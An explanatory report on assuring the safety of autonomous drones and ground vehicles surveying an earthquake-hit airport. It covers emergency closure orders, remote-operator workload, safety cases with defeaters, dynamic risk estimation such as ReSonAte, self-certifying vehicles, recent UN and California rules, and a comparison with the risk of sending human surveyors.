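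No national equivalent was in force when Representative Kevin Mullin proposed one in July 2026. His bill would create standard procedures for driverless vehicles that meet emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures (Maxwell, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, 2026). It is called the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). Earlier that month, the federal road-safety regulator had warned robotaxi companies to stop blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of July (KFBK News Radio, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*, 2026).

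Federal law could also weaken California's rules. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech notes that the required voice link is a design requirement, and that the federal regulator may have the sole right to set such requirements. The geofencing duty governs the company's conduct, so it seems less open to challenge on those grounds.

### Orders that cannot get through

A geofencing order goes from the official to the company, then to the vehicle. Both steps need a working network, and so does the voice link, which connects the official to remote staff rather than to the car's software. If the official's phone, the company's systems and the vehicle's connection each work 90 percent of the time and fail independently, the order arrives about 73 percent of the time. But an earthquake that cuts power to the phone masts can stop all the orders in a district at once.

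The regulations require manufacturers to use a redundant network, monitor the link continuously, and describe what the vehicle does if the link degrades or fails, but they let the manufacturer choose that response. An official who sends a lawful order may therefore not know whether an unreachable car will stop, pull over or finish its trip.

Expiry times create another gap, because an official can extend a closure after the drone has lost contact. Suppose rescuers close the area around the second office for 60 minutes, the drone loses contact after 40, and the rescuers extend the closure after 50. The drone would return at minute 60, as the rules it received allow, and fly into a search that is still under way.

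The survey vehicles could treat a closure as in force until somebody lifts it. That protects the rescuers, but the message lifting the closure can also get lost, which might keep the vehicles away from the office for the rest of the mission. A better rule would let the drone approach after the closure expires, stop while it is still too far away to be heard, and look for people before going closer. If it could not tell whether the search had ended, it would go to another site.

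Rescuers also need a way to give orders without the wider network. They could use a short-range radio beacon that means "keep out", or a large stop button on the ground vehicle. California's rules mention override systems that let police and firefighters immobilise or move a vehicle, and some such systems could work without a connection. An override on the ground vehicle would not affect a drone 60 metres up, so the drone needs the beacon.

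A local signal is easier to forge than an order sent through the company. The vehicles can accept "stop" or "keep out" from anyone nearby, because a false one mostly wastes time. They should require a cryptographic signature from the relief authority before they accept a new site. Someone with a few beacons could still close every route to the airport, so the vehicles should record where each signal came from and report suspicious patterns when they regain contact.

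### How much one person can supervise

Every scheme that relies on approval assumes a person with enough time to consider the request. A simple estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle is

n = (N + I) / I,

where N is how long a vehicle works on its own between requests and I is how long each request occupies the person. If a vehicle works for 18 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can handle at most (18 + 2) / 2 = 10 vehicles.

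This upper limit assumes that the requests arrive one after another. If an aftershock makes all ten vehicles send requests at once, the last one waits 18 minutes for an operator. The backlog of remote requests in the San Francisco blackout also came from a single event that affected many cars. Enough staff for an ordinary day may therefore be too few for a disaster. By this formula, one person can easily handle two survey vehicles, but that operator may also be answering the relief authority's calls and directing people on the ground.

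Figures from actual operations don't easily show how many vehicles one person can safely supervise. In DARPA's underground competition, one person commanded a whole team of robots, which suggests that a trained operator can direct several machines that explore on their own and have no bystanders to endanger. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in spring 2026 and reportedly had about 70 remote assistants, or roughly 55 cars for each assistant even if all of them were on duty. Those cars seldom needed help, so the ratio doesn't establish that one person could judge 55 disaster scenes. Neither example measures how often a remote person gives a vehicle the wrong answer.

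California's 2026 rules set licensing and training standards for remote staff who assist autonomous vehicles. They also require a manufacturer's safety case to describe what data the assistants receive, the average and maximum delay on the link, and how the company tested its operations with those delays. Senator Dave Cortese's June summary of SB 1246, published by the California State Senate, describes a version of the bill that would have gone further by setting minimum staffing standards and requiring remote staff to work in the United States and hold California driving licences. Although a California licence may help an assistant recognise local road signs, it is little help in judging whether a cracked wall will stand.

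Delay limits what even a skilled operator can approve. Suppose the drone requests permission to land in a yard. Its picture takes one second to reach the operator, who takes five seconds to decide, and the answer takes another second to return. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 10.5 metres, enough to cross the drone's ten-metre margin. The operator can approve the yard, but the drone must check that it is still empty and be allowed to abandon the landing without further approval.

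Remote operators can also judge a scene only by what the vehicle sends them. A drone's camera could clearly show a silent crowd without revealing that the people were listening for a voice. An operator who has worked with rescue teams might recognise the scene, while one trained on traffic might approve a closer look. Before a mission, the relief authority could test operators on recorded scenes from past disasters, including some that call for a refusal, and count how many dangerous requests they approve. It should run the test at the pace of a busy mission, with several requests waiting, because an operator who does well with ten minutes for each picture may do much worse with 30 seconds.

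## Building the safety case

Before the survey vehicles leave, the relief authority has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, given the available proofs, tests, monitors and rules about authority. The developers can use a safety case to set out why they think it is, and others can then check that reasoning step by step.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the ground vehicle stops at least 10 metres from anyone standing in its path". The evidence for it might be 200 braking tests and a test of the laser scanner that detects people. The argument is the explanation of why this evidence supports the claim, and the context is the set of conditions in which the claim applies, such as a speed of at most 2 metres per second. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the connection between them.

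Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an international standard on assurance, an argument is valid only if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are (cited in NCC Group, 2026). Suppose the claim is that the vehicle will stop at least 10 metres from a person, and tests show that the scanner detects people up to 12 metres away and that the vehicle stops within 3 metres of detecting somebody. Both results can be true while the claim is false, because a vehicle that takes 3 metres to stop must detect the person from at least 13 metres away. An assessor who only counted passed tests could miss this.

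Some defeaters need judgement rather than calculation. For example, the braking tests may have used clean brick, while wet plaster covers the rubble in the town. The developers can repeat the tests on plaster, restrict the claim to dry ground, or leave the doubt in the case and let the relief authority decide whether to accept it. In a report for Dstl, a British defence research laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for defeaters and for arguments about hazard analysis, safety monitors and systems that change over time.

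### A case for the airport survey

The top claim is that the vehicles do not harm people or obstruct rescue, whatever goals they adopt. Nobody can show that the risk is zero, so suppose the relief authority accepts such an outcome in at most 1 percent of missions. The context is the three named sites, daylight, wind below a stated limit and intermittent radio. Four narrower claims support the top one:

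| Claim | Evidence the developers can get | Defeaters that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The safety constraints hold whatever the goal | Proofs about each controller, braking tests, monitor trials with injected faults | A kind of harm missing from the list; a sensor that misjudges distance |
| Every change of goal is sound | Verification of a small program that checks new goals; replayed missions | A false belief behind the change; a permitted goal that gets in rescuers' way |
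| The vehicles recognise dangerous new situations in time | Tests with withheld categories; measured false-alarm rates | Dangers that look familiar; dangers nobody has thought to test |
| A safe state is always within reach | Battery and range tests; a survey of refuges | An aftershock that ruins several refuges at once |

The first claim depends on the quality of the list of constraints. Suppose a rescuer who reviews the draft points out that the list omits the drone's noise, and the developers measure 70 decibels at 10 metres. In the open, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the level would be about 46 decibels at 160 metres. If the rescuers can work with that, the developers can add a constraint that keeps the drone at least 160 metres from any building under search. Rescuers know of harms that vehicle designers have never encountered, so they should read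 the case while the developers can still change it.

A change of goal is sound if it meets the conditions on charge, refuges, closed areas and approval, even if a better goal is available. A small program can check these conditions, and the developers can verify that program without verifying the planner or language model that proposed the goal. However, if the vehicle's map is out of date, the program may accept a yard as a refuge even though it has since filled with rubble.

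For the third claim, the developers need tests that cover many kinds of situation. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) describes such an approach for an autonomous drone in a mine. It includes a way to develop diverse test cases and monitors the drone in real time to detect safety violations. The survey team could combine five kinds of surface, five levels of dust, five sizes of crowd and five qualities of radio link to make 625 situations. Testing all 625 would provide good evidence about those four conditions, but no evidence about conditions the team hadn't listed.

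A simple formula shows how much each claim matters to the total:

risk ≤ k + u[m + (1 − m)f].

Here k is the chance per mission of harm in situations that the model covers, and u is the chance of meeting a dangerous situation that it doesn't cover. The vehicle fails to recognise such a situation with probability m, and its fallback fails with probability f even when it does. Suppose k is 0.1 percent, u is 5 percent, m is 40 percent and f is 5 percent. The limit is then

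0.1% + 5% × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 2.25%,

which is more than twice what the relief authority accepts. If the developers perfected the constraints and the goal checker, so that k was zero, the figure would fall only to 2.15 percent. Halving m would bring it to 1.3 percent. Reducing u to 1 percent, for instance by keeping the vehicles away from crowds and searches, would bring it to about 0.5 percent.

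With these values, the developers gain most by restricting where the vehicles may go. But the values are invented, and in practice u and m are the hardest to measure. If u were 3 percent, the restricted mission would carry a risk of 1.4 percent and exceed the limit. The case should therefore include the total for several values of u and m, so that the relief authority can judge how much the total depends on guesses.

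### Why a case written before departure goes out of date

Fisher, Collins and colleagues write in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that much of today's certification assumes a system faces a finite set of hazards, that engineers can identify them beforehand, and that the set stays the same for the life of the system. A vehicle in an earthquake zone can violate all three assumptions. *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* makes the related point that the ability to respond to the unexpected makes these systems both valuable and hard to assure.

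The vehicle can change as well as the town. A knock may move the laser scanner by two degrees, after which earlier tests of the scanner no longer match the vehicle. Even small chances of change add up. If the case depends on 40 statements about the vehicle and its surroundings, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of staying true through the mission, the chance that all 40 stay true is only about 67 percent.

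Developers can write a broader safety case that assumes the worst conditions throughout. This works for some constraints, such as a braking distance based on the most slippery surface, but others make the vehicle much less useful. If the worst battery in the fleet lasts 900 seconds instead of 1,200, a fixed case has to require every drone to turn back after 420 seconds instead of 570, which cuts its range from 5.7 km to 4.2 km.

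In their review of novelty detection, Hodge and colleagues argue that a safety case must include evidence that the system will keep operating safely, and that the system must log any violation that would invalidate the case. Between missions, software can help people keep the case current. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a tool that regenerates the argument whenever a formal specification or its verification result changes, and demonstrates it on a scenario with a nuclear inspection robot. But a goal can change many times in one mission, so other researchers have tried to update the case, or at least the estimate of risk behind it, while the vehicle is operating.

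### Updating the case during a mission

The closest work to the airport survey is *A Dynamic Assurance Framework for an Autonomous Survey Drone*, by Ryan Conmy, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Stefanakos (2024). They want to avoid the waste of always assuming the worst. Their framework continually updates measures of confidence and connects them to the safety case through dialectic arguments, which set out reasons for and against a claim. They examine two monitors in detail and link the one for battery charge to the safety case.

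Suppose the survey drone's safety case includes the claim that it can always fly home, and cold weather makes the estimate of remaining charge less certain. With a dialectic argument, the program would attach this doubt to the claim about flying home and to anything that depends on it, such as permission to start surveying the second office. The claim about keeping clear of people would be unaffected. An operator would learn which part of the case was in doubt, which is more useful than a general battery warning.

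*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes ENTRUST, a method in which engineers write the argument for the assurance case but leave placeholders for evidence that depends on the system's current configuration. Each time the software reconfigures itself, it fills the placeholders with new evidence that the requirements still hold, and keeps every version of the case for auditors. One of the paper's examples is an underwater vehicle.

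Goal changes could be handled the same way. For each new goal, the safety case might have placeholders for the charge needed, the nearest refuge and the operator's approval. The vehicle would adopt the goal only after filling all three, and an investigator could later read the version of the case that was in force when the drone left the airport. ENTRUST also lets people endorse major changes, though a survey vehicle without radio contact would have to operate without their endorsement.

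*AC-ROS* (2020) goes further by using the assurance case to guide the vehicle. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is widely used software for connecting a robot's sensors, programs and motors, but it does not by itself ensure that a robot still meets its requirements after it adapts. The software described in *AC-ROS* reads a graphical model of the assurance case and uses it in a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and action. For example, if the ground vehicle's case required a position accurate to one metre and the satellite signal failed, such a loop could switch to another way of finding the position or slow the vehicle down.

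The researchers implemented and tested AC-ROS on EvoRally, an autonomous vehicle one-fifth the size of a car. The test is good evidence that software can use an assurance case directly, but weaker evidence that this approach would work for the airport survey, because adapting to meet a fixed set of requirements is easier than deciding which requirements a new goal creates.

### Estimating risk with ReSonAte

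*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues) describes a program that estimates the risk of an accident as conditions change. It uses a bow-tie diagram, which has threats on the left, loss of control in the middle and harm on the right. Between them are barriers, such as software that slows the car in time and an emergency brake that acts if the software doesn't. Each threat has a rate and each barrier has a chance of working, and both can depend on the current state s, which includes the weather, faults and the output of monitors.

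For one threat and two barriers, the estimated rate of harm is

R(harm | s) = R(threat | s) × (1 − P₁(s)) × (1 − P₂(s)),

where P₁ and P₂ are the chances that the barriers work. Suppose people step in front of the ground vehicle six times an hour, and in clear air the planner slows down in time 99 percent of the time and the emergency brake works 83 percent of the time. The rate is 6 × 0.01 × 0.17, or about one collision in 98 hours. If dust lowers the two barriers to 90 and 5 percent, the rate becomes 6 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.57 per hour, 56 times as high. The 83 and 5 percent are close to what Hartsell and colleagues found for their simulated car's emergency brake in dry weather and heavy rain.

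They estimated these chances by simulating one threat at a time. If a barrier fails in k of n scenes with a given condition, its estimated chance of working is

1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Twenty scenes without a failure give an estimate of about 95 percent. A condition that engineers listed but never simulated gets an estimate of 50 percent, which is suitably cautious for most barriers. A condition they did not list has no effect on the estimate.

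The researchers compared ReSonAte's estimates with the outcomes of 608 simulated scenes, in which they varied the weather and added faults such as blurred or blocked cameras. The car averaged 0.829 collisions per minute. The actual collisions were about 26 trillion times as probable under ReSonAte's changing estimates as under a fixed rate of 0.829 (a difference of 30.9 in natural log-likelihood). This is strong evidence that ReSonAte distinguishes more dangerous scenes from less dangerous ones.

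The estimates were less accurate as absolute numbers. ReSonAte estimated two collisions per minute where the trend line through the data gives about 1.3. It estimated 0.4 where the line for the safer scenes gives about 0.5, and underestimating risk in apparently safe conditions is the more dangerous error. A vehicle safe enough to drive in a town would crash thousands of times less often than this simulated car. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that unbiased random simulation would seldom produce the rare combinations that cause harm in such a vehicle.

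They also tried ReSonAte on a simulated underwater vehicle following a pipeline. When one thruster fell to 60 percent efficiency, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. They were still validating this estimate over more runs.

ReSonAte's own calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs increased the time for each of the car's decisions from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel about two metres in the extra time.

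Each hazard has a risk threshold tied to a claim in the safety case. If the estimated risk exceeds the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and the vehicle carries out a contingency plan such as stopping or surfacing. A goal-reasoning program could also use the estimate to compare goals before choosing one, but it would need to forecast the risk of pursuing each goal, which Hartsell and colleagues leave for future work. They assume that the program knows the environmental conditions and that the barriers fail independently.

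### Vehicles that check their own certificates

A damaged vehicle needs a way to tell whether its certificate still applies. Fisher and colleagues call this self-certification, by which they mean only that the vehicle can detect when it has left the bounds of its certificate, or is about to, and stop the problem from getting worse. They do not expect the vehicle to re-certify itself.

In one design, a decision-making program consults a safety model and a self model. Engineers derive the safety model from the original certification. The self model describes the vehicle's parts and how each should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the program can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned. It can then alert the operator, change the mission or rely on other sensors. Two more models describe the vehicle's tasks and its interactions with people.

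Their worked example is a drone that must send its status at least once a second, which they write as

□◇≤₁ send(flightStatus, user).

The self model includes the rule

working(antenna) ⇔ (send(x, user) ∧ receive(y, user)),

which means that the antenna works exactly when the drone can both send and receive. A health monitor then detects that the antenna is damaged. From this, the safety monitor concludes that the drone cannot send, so it has broken its requirement. The decision-making program may find that the drone can still send, or it may find another way to continue safely. If neither is possible, it makes an emergency landing.

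The monitor's conclusion doesn't follow from the rule. A broken antenna means only that the drone can't send, can't receive, or can't do either. The mistake is a cautious one and the program can correct it, but it occurs in a model with only one rule, and a real self model might have hundreds.

Fisher and colleagues present a design but no experiment. They would write the monitors by hand at first, because extracting them from long, informal safety cases is likely to be extremely complex. The survey vehicles would also need different requirements from the drone in the example. An undamaged drone with intermittent radio would break a rule requiring contact once a second whenever it flew behind an office, so its certificate would have to state what it may do without contact.

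### Assuring the software that updates the case

The main objection to all these methods is that the updating software can itself be wrong. *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* examines how much confidence to place in the claims in the current version of a changing case. It states that existing numerical methods for measuring confidence cannot account for changes during operation or for defeaters.

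Suppose some claim in the safety case becomes false in 2 percent of missions, and the updating software detects this nine times out of ten. Undetected false claims then remain in 0.2 percent of missions. If the software can also loosen limits, and wrongly does so in 1 percent of missions, the total error rate is about 1.2 percent. This is still lower than 2 percent, but the software now causes most of the remaining errors.

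One remedy is to let the software withdraw permissions but never grant them. For example, it could forbid the second office because the battery is weak, and only a person could allow it again. The developers then have much less to prove about the updater, since its errors mostly cause delays. They still have to show that the vehicle has somewhere safe to go when it loses a permission.

A strict version of this rule would also remove the gain that Ryan Conmy and colleagues want, because the drone could never fly farther than the worst case allows. Engineers can recover most of that gain by approving several limits before departure, along with the measurement each requires. A drone could then fly out 5.7 km if its battery passed a load test that morning and 4.2 km if it did not. The software would select from limits people had already accepted, and developers would have to assure only the test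 and the selection.

People can also take part in the updates. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) connects the assurance case to the system that operators use to monitor a vehicle. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) derives safety indicators for an autonomous aircraft that taxis at an airport, then uses the measurements to revise the risk assessment. Both ideas suit the airport survey while the radio works and after the vehicles return. From the time radio contact is lost until they return, the vehicles have only the limits that people approved beforehand.

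### What current rules say about leaving the ODD

Three established documents address the operational design domain (ODD) in different ways. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, including what the vehicle does when it leaves its ODD. The University of York's SACE guidance, published in 2022, covers autonomous systems in complex environments and has a separate stage for operation outside the intended context. ISO 21448, whose current edition dates from 2022, allows engineers to deal with an unsafe scenario by restricting the vehicle's functions to avoid it.

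UL 4600 and SACE could accommodate a vehicle that chooses its own goals, since they call for a safety argument but do not prescribe a design. The developers would have to argue that the vehicle's goal changes are sound. ISO 21448 fits less well because it starts from intended functions, and a goal the vehicle sets during a trip may serve none of them.

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system. The rules come in two texts with the same technical requirements. The first is a global technical regulation that countries can write into their own law. The second, UN Regulation No. 185, lets participating countries recognise each other's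 approvals.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, while Autonomous Vehicle International expected them to take effect within about a month. The two dates may each apply to a different one of the two texts.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that within its operational design domain (ODD), a vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable injuries. If the vehicle relies on a person to take over and that person does not respond, it must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. A developer couldn't excuse a failure in a reasonably foreseeable situation, such as an earthquake closing a road in San Francisco, just because nobody on the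 team had thought of it.

The rules treat choosing a destination and planning a route as separate from the task of driving. A goal-reasoning program could therefore choose destinations for an approved driving system much as a passenger does. On this reading, the rules don't rule out such a program but include no assessment of its choices, so they would support the claim about safety constraints but not the claim about goal changes.

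The rules concern road vehicles, so they do not cover the drone, and they may not fit the ground vehicle either. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* reports that experts working on the regulations think delivery robots and urban shuttles may need their own categories. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the drafting group has postponed work on remote assistance and a common way of describing ODDs, and it lists safety-case requirements for improvement. Final proposals for the next phase of amendments are due by January 2029.

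China is writing mandatory national standards on the same basis. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards will set more detailed requirements for Level 3 vehicles, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 vehicles, which don't within their ODD. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the draft was complete and awaiting approval in June. California's 2026 rules come closest to covering goal changes because they allow a remote assistant to give the car revised goals, but a person chooses those goals.

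### Comparing the vehicles with sending people

A taxi passenger can usually take another taxi, so a robotaxi has to be about as safe as a human driver. Without the survey vehicles, however, people may have to inspect the damaged offices. In *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments*, Ryan, Badyal and Sze (2024) count access to hazardous places among the benefits of drones. A relief authority might therefore accept a vehicle that would be too dangerous for ordinary streets if using it is less dangerous than sending people.

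Suppose two surveyors would spend nine hours in and around the offices, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance per hour of being killed. The chance of a death is about 18/5,000, or 0.36 percent. If the vehicles would kill a bystander in 0.05 percent of missions, sending them instead cuts the risk of a death by about six-sevenths. Even if people had to go in after half of the missions to check the results, the total risk would be about 0.23 percent. A faster survey might also bring relief flights in sooner and save people not counted here.

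Safety work already uses comparisons of this kind. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) covers how to argue a balance of risks, and UN News (2026) reports that new UN rules require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver.

The comparison is hard to prove. By the calculation used earlier for clean test records, a team would need about 830 missions without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that the vehicles cause a death in fewer than 0.36 percent of missions. No one knows the surveyors' risk precisely either, and people under pressure to send the vehicles could choose a high figure for it.

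The risk also moves from surveyors, who are trained and have agreed to go, to the residents under the drone, who have neither trained nor agreed. In the example, the vehicles reduce the total risk but raise the risk to residents from nearly nothing to 0.05 percent. This increase doesn't show in an average across both groups, so the safety case needs a separate limit on the risk to people who have no say in the mission. The relief authority should set that limit before an emergency.

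The comparison must also use the best alternative. A person can photograph a runway by flying a drone from the edge of the airfield, without going near a damaged building, so for that site the authority has to compare the autonomous vehicles with the piloted drone. Robin Murphy considers it normally unethical to bring an untried robot to a disaster, a view that is strongest where a tried one could do the job.

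How much risk a vehicle can justify depends on the other ways of achieving its goal, which change when the goal does. Some risk may be justified while the ground vehicle inspects a cracked office, because surveyors would otherwise be in danger. If the drone then decides to hover above a crowd as a radio relay, that justification no longer applies, because a portable mast could carry the signal without endangering anyone. The relief authority could set a higher risk limit for each goal for which it has compared the vehicle with the alternative, and have the goal checker apply the ordinary limit to every goal the vehicles come up with themselves.
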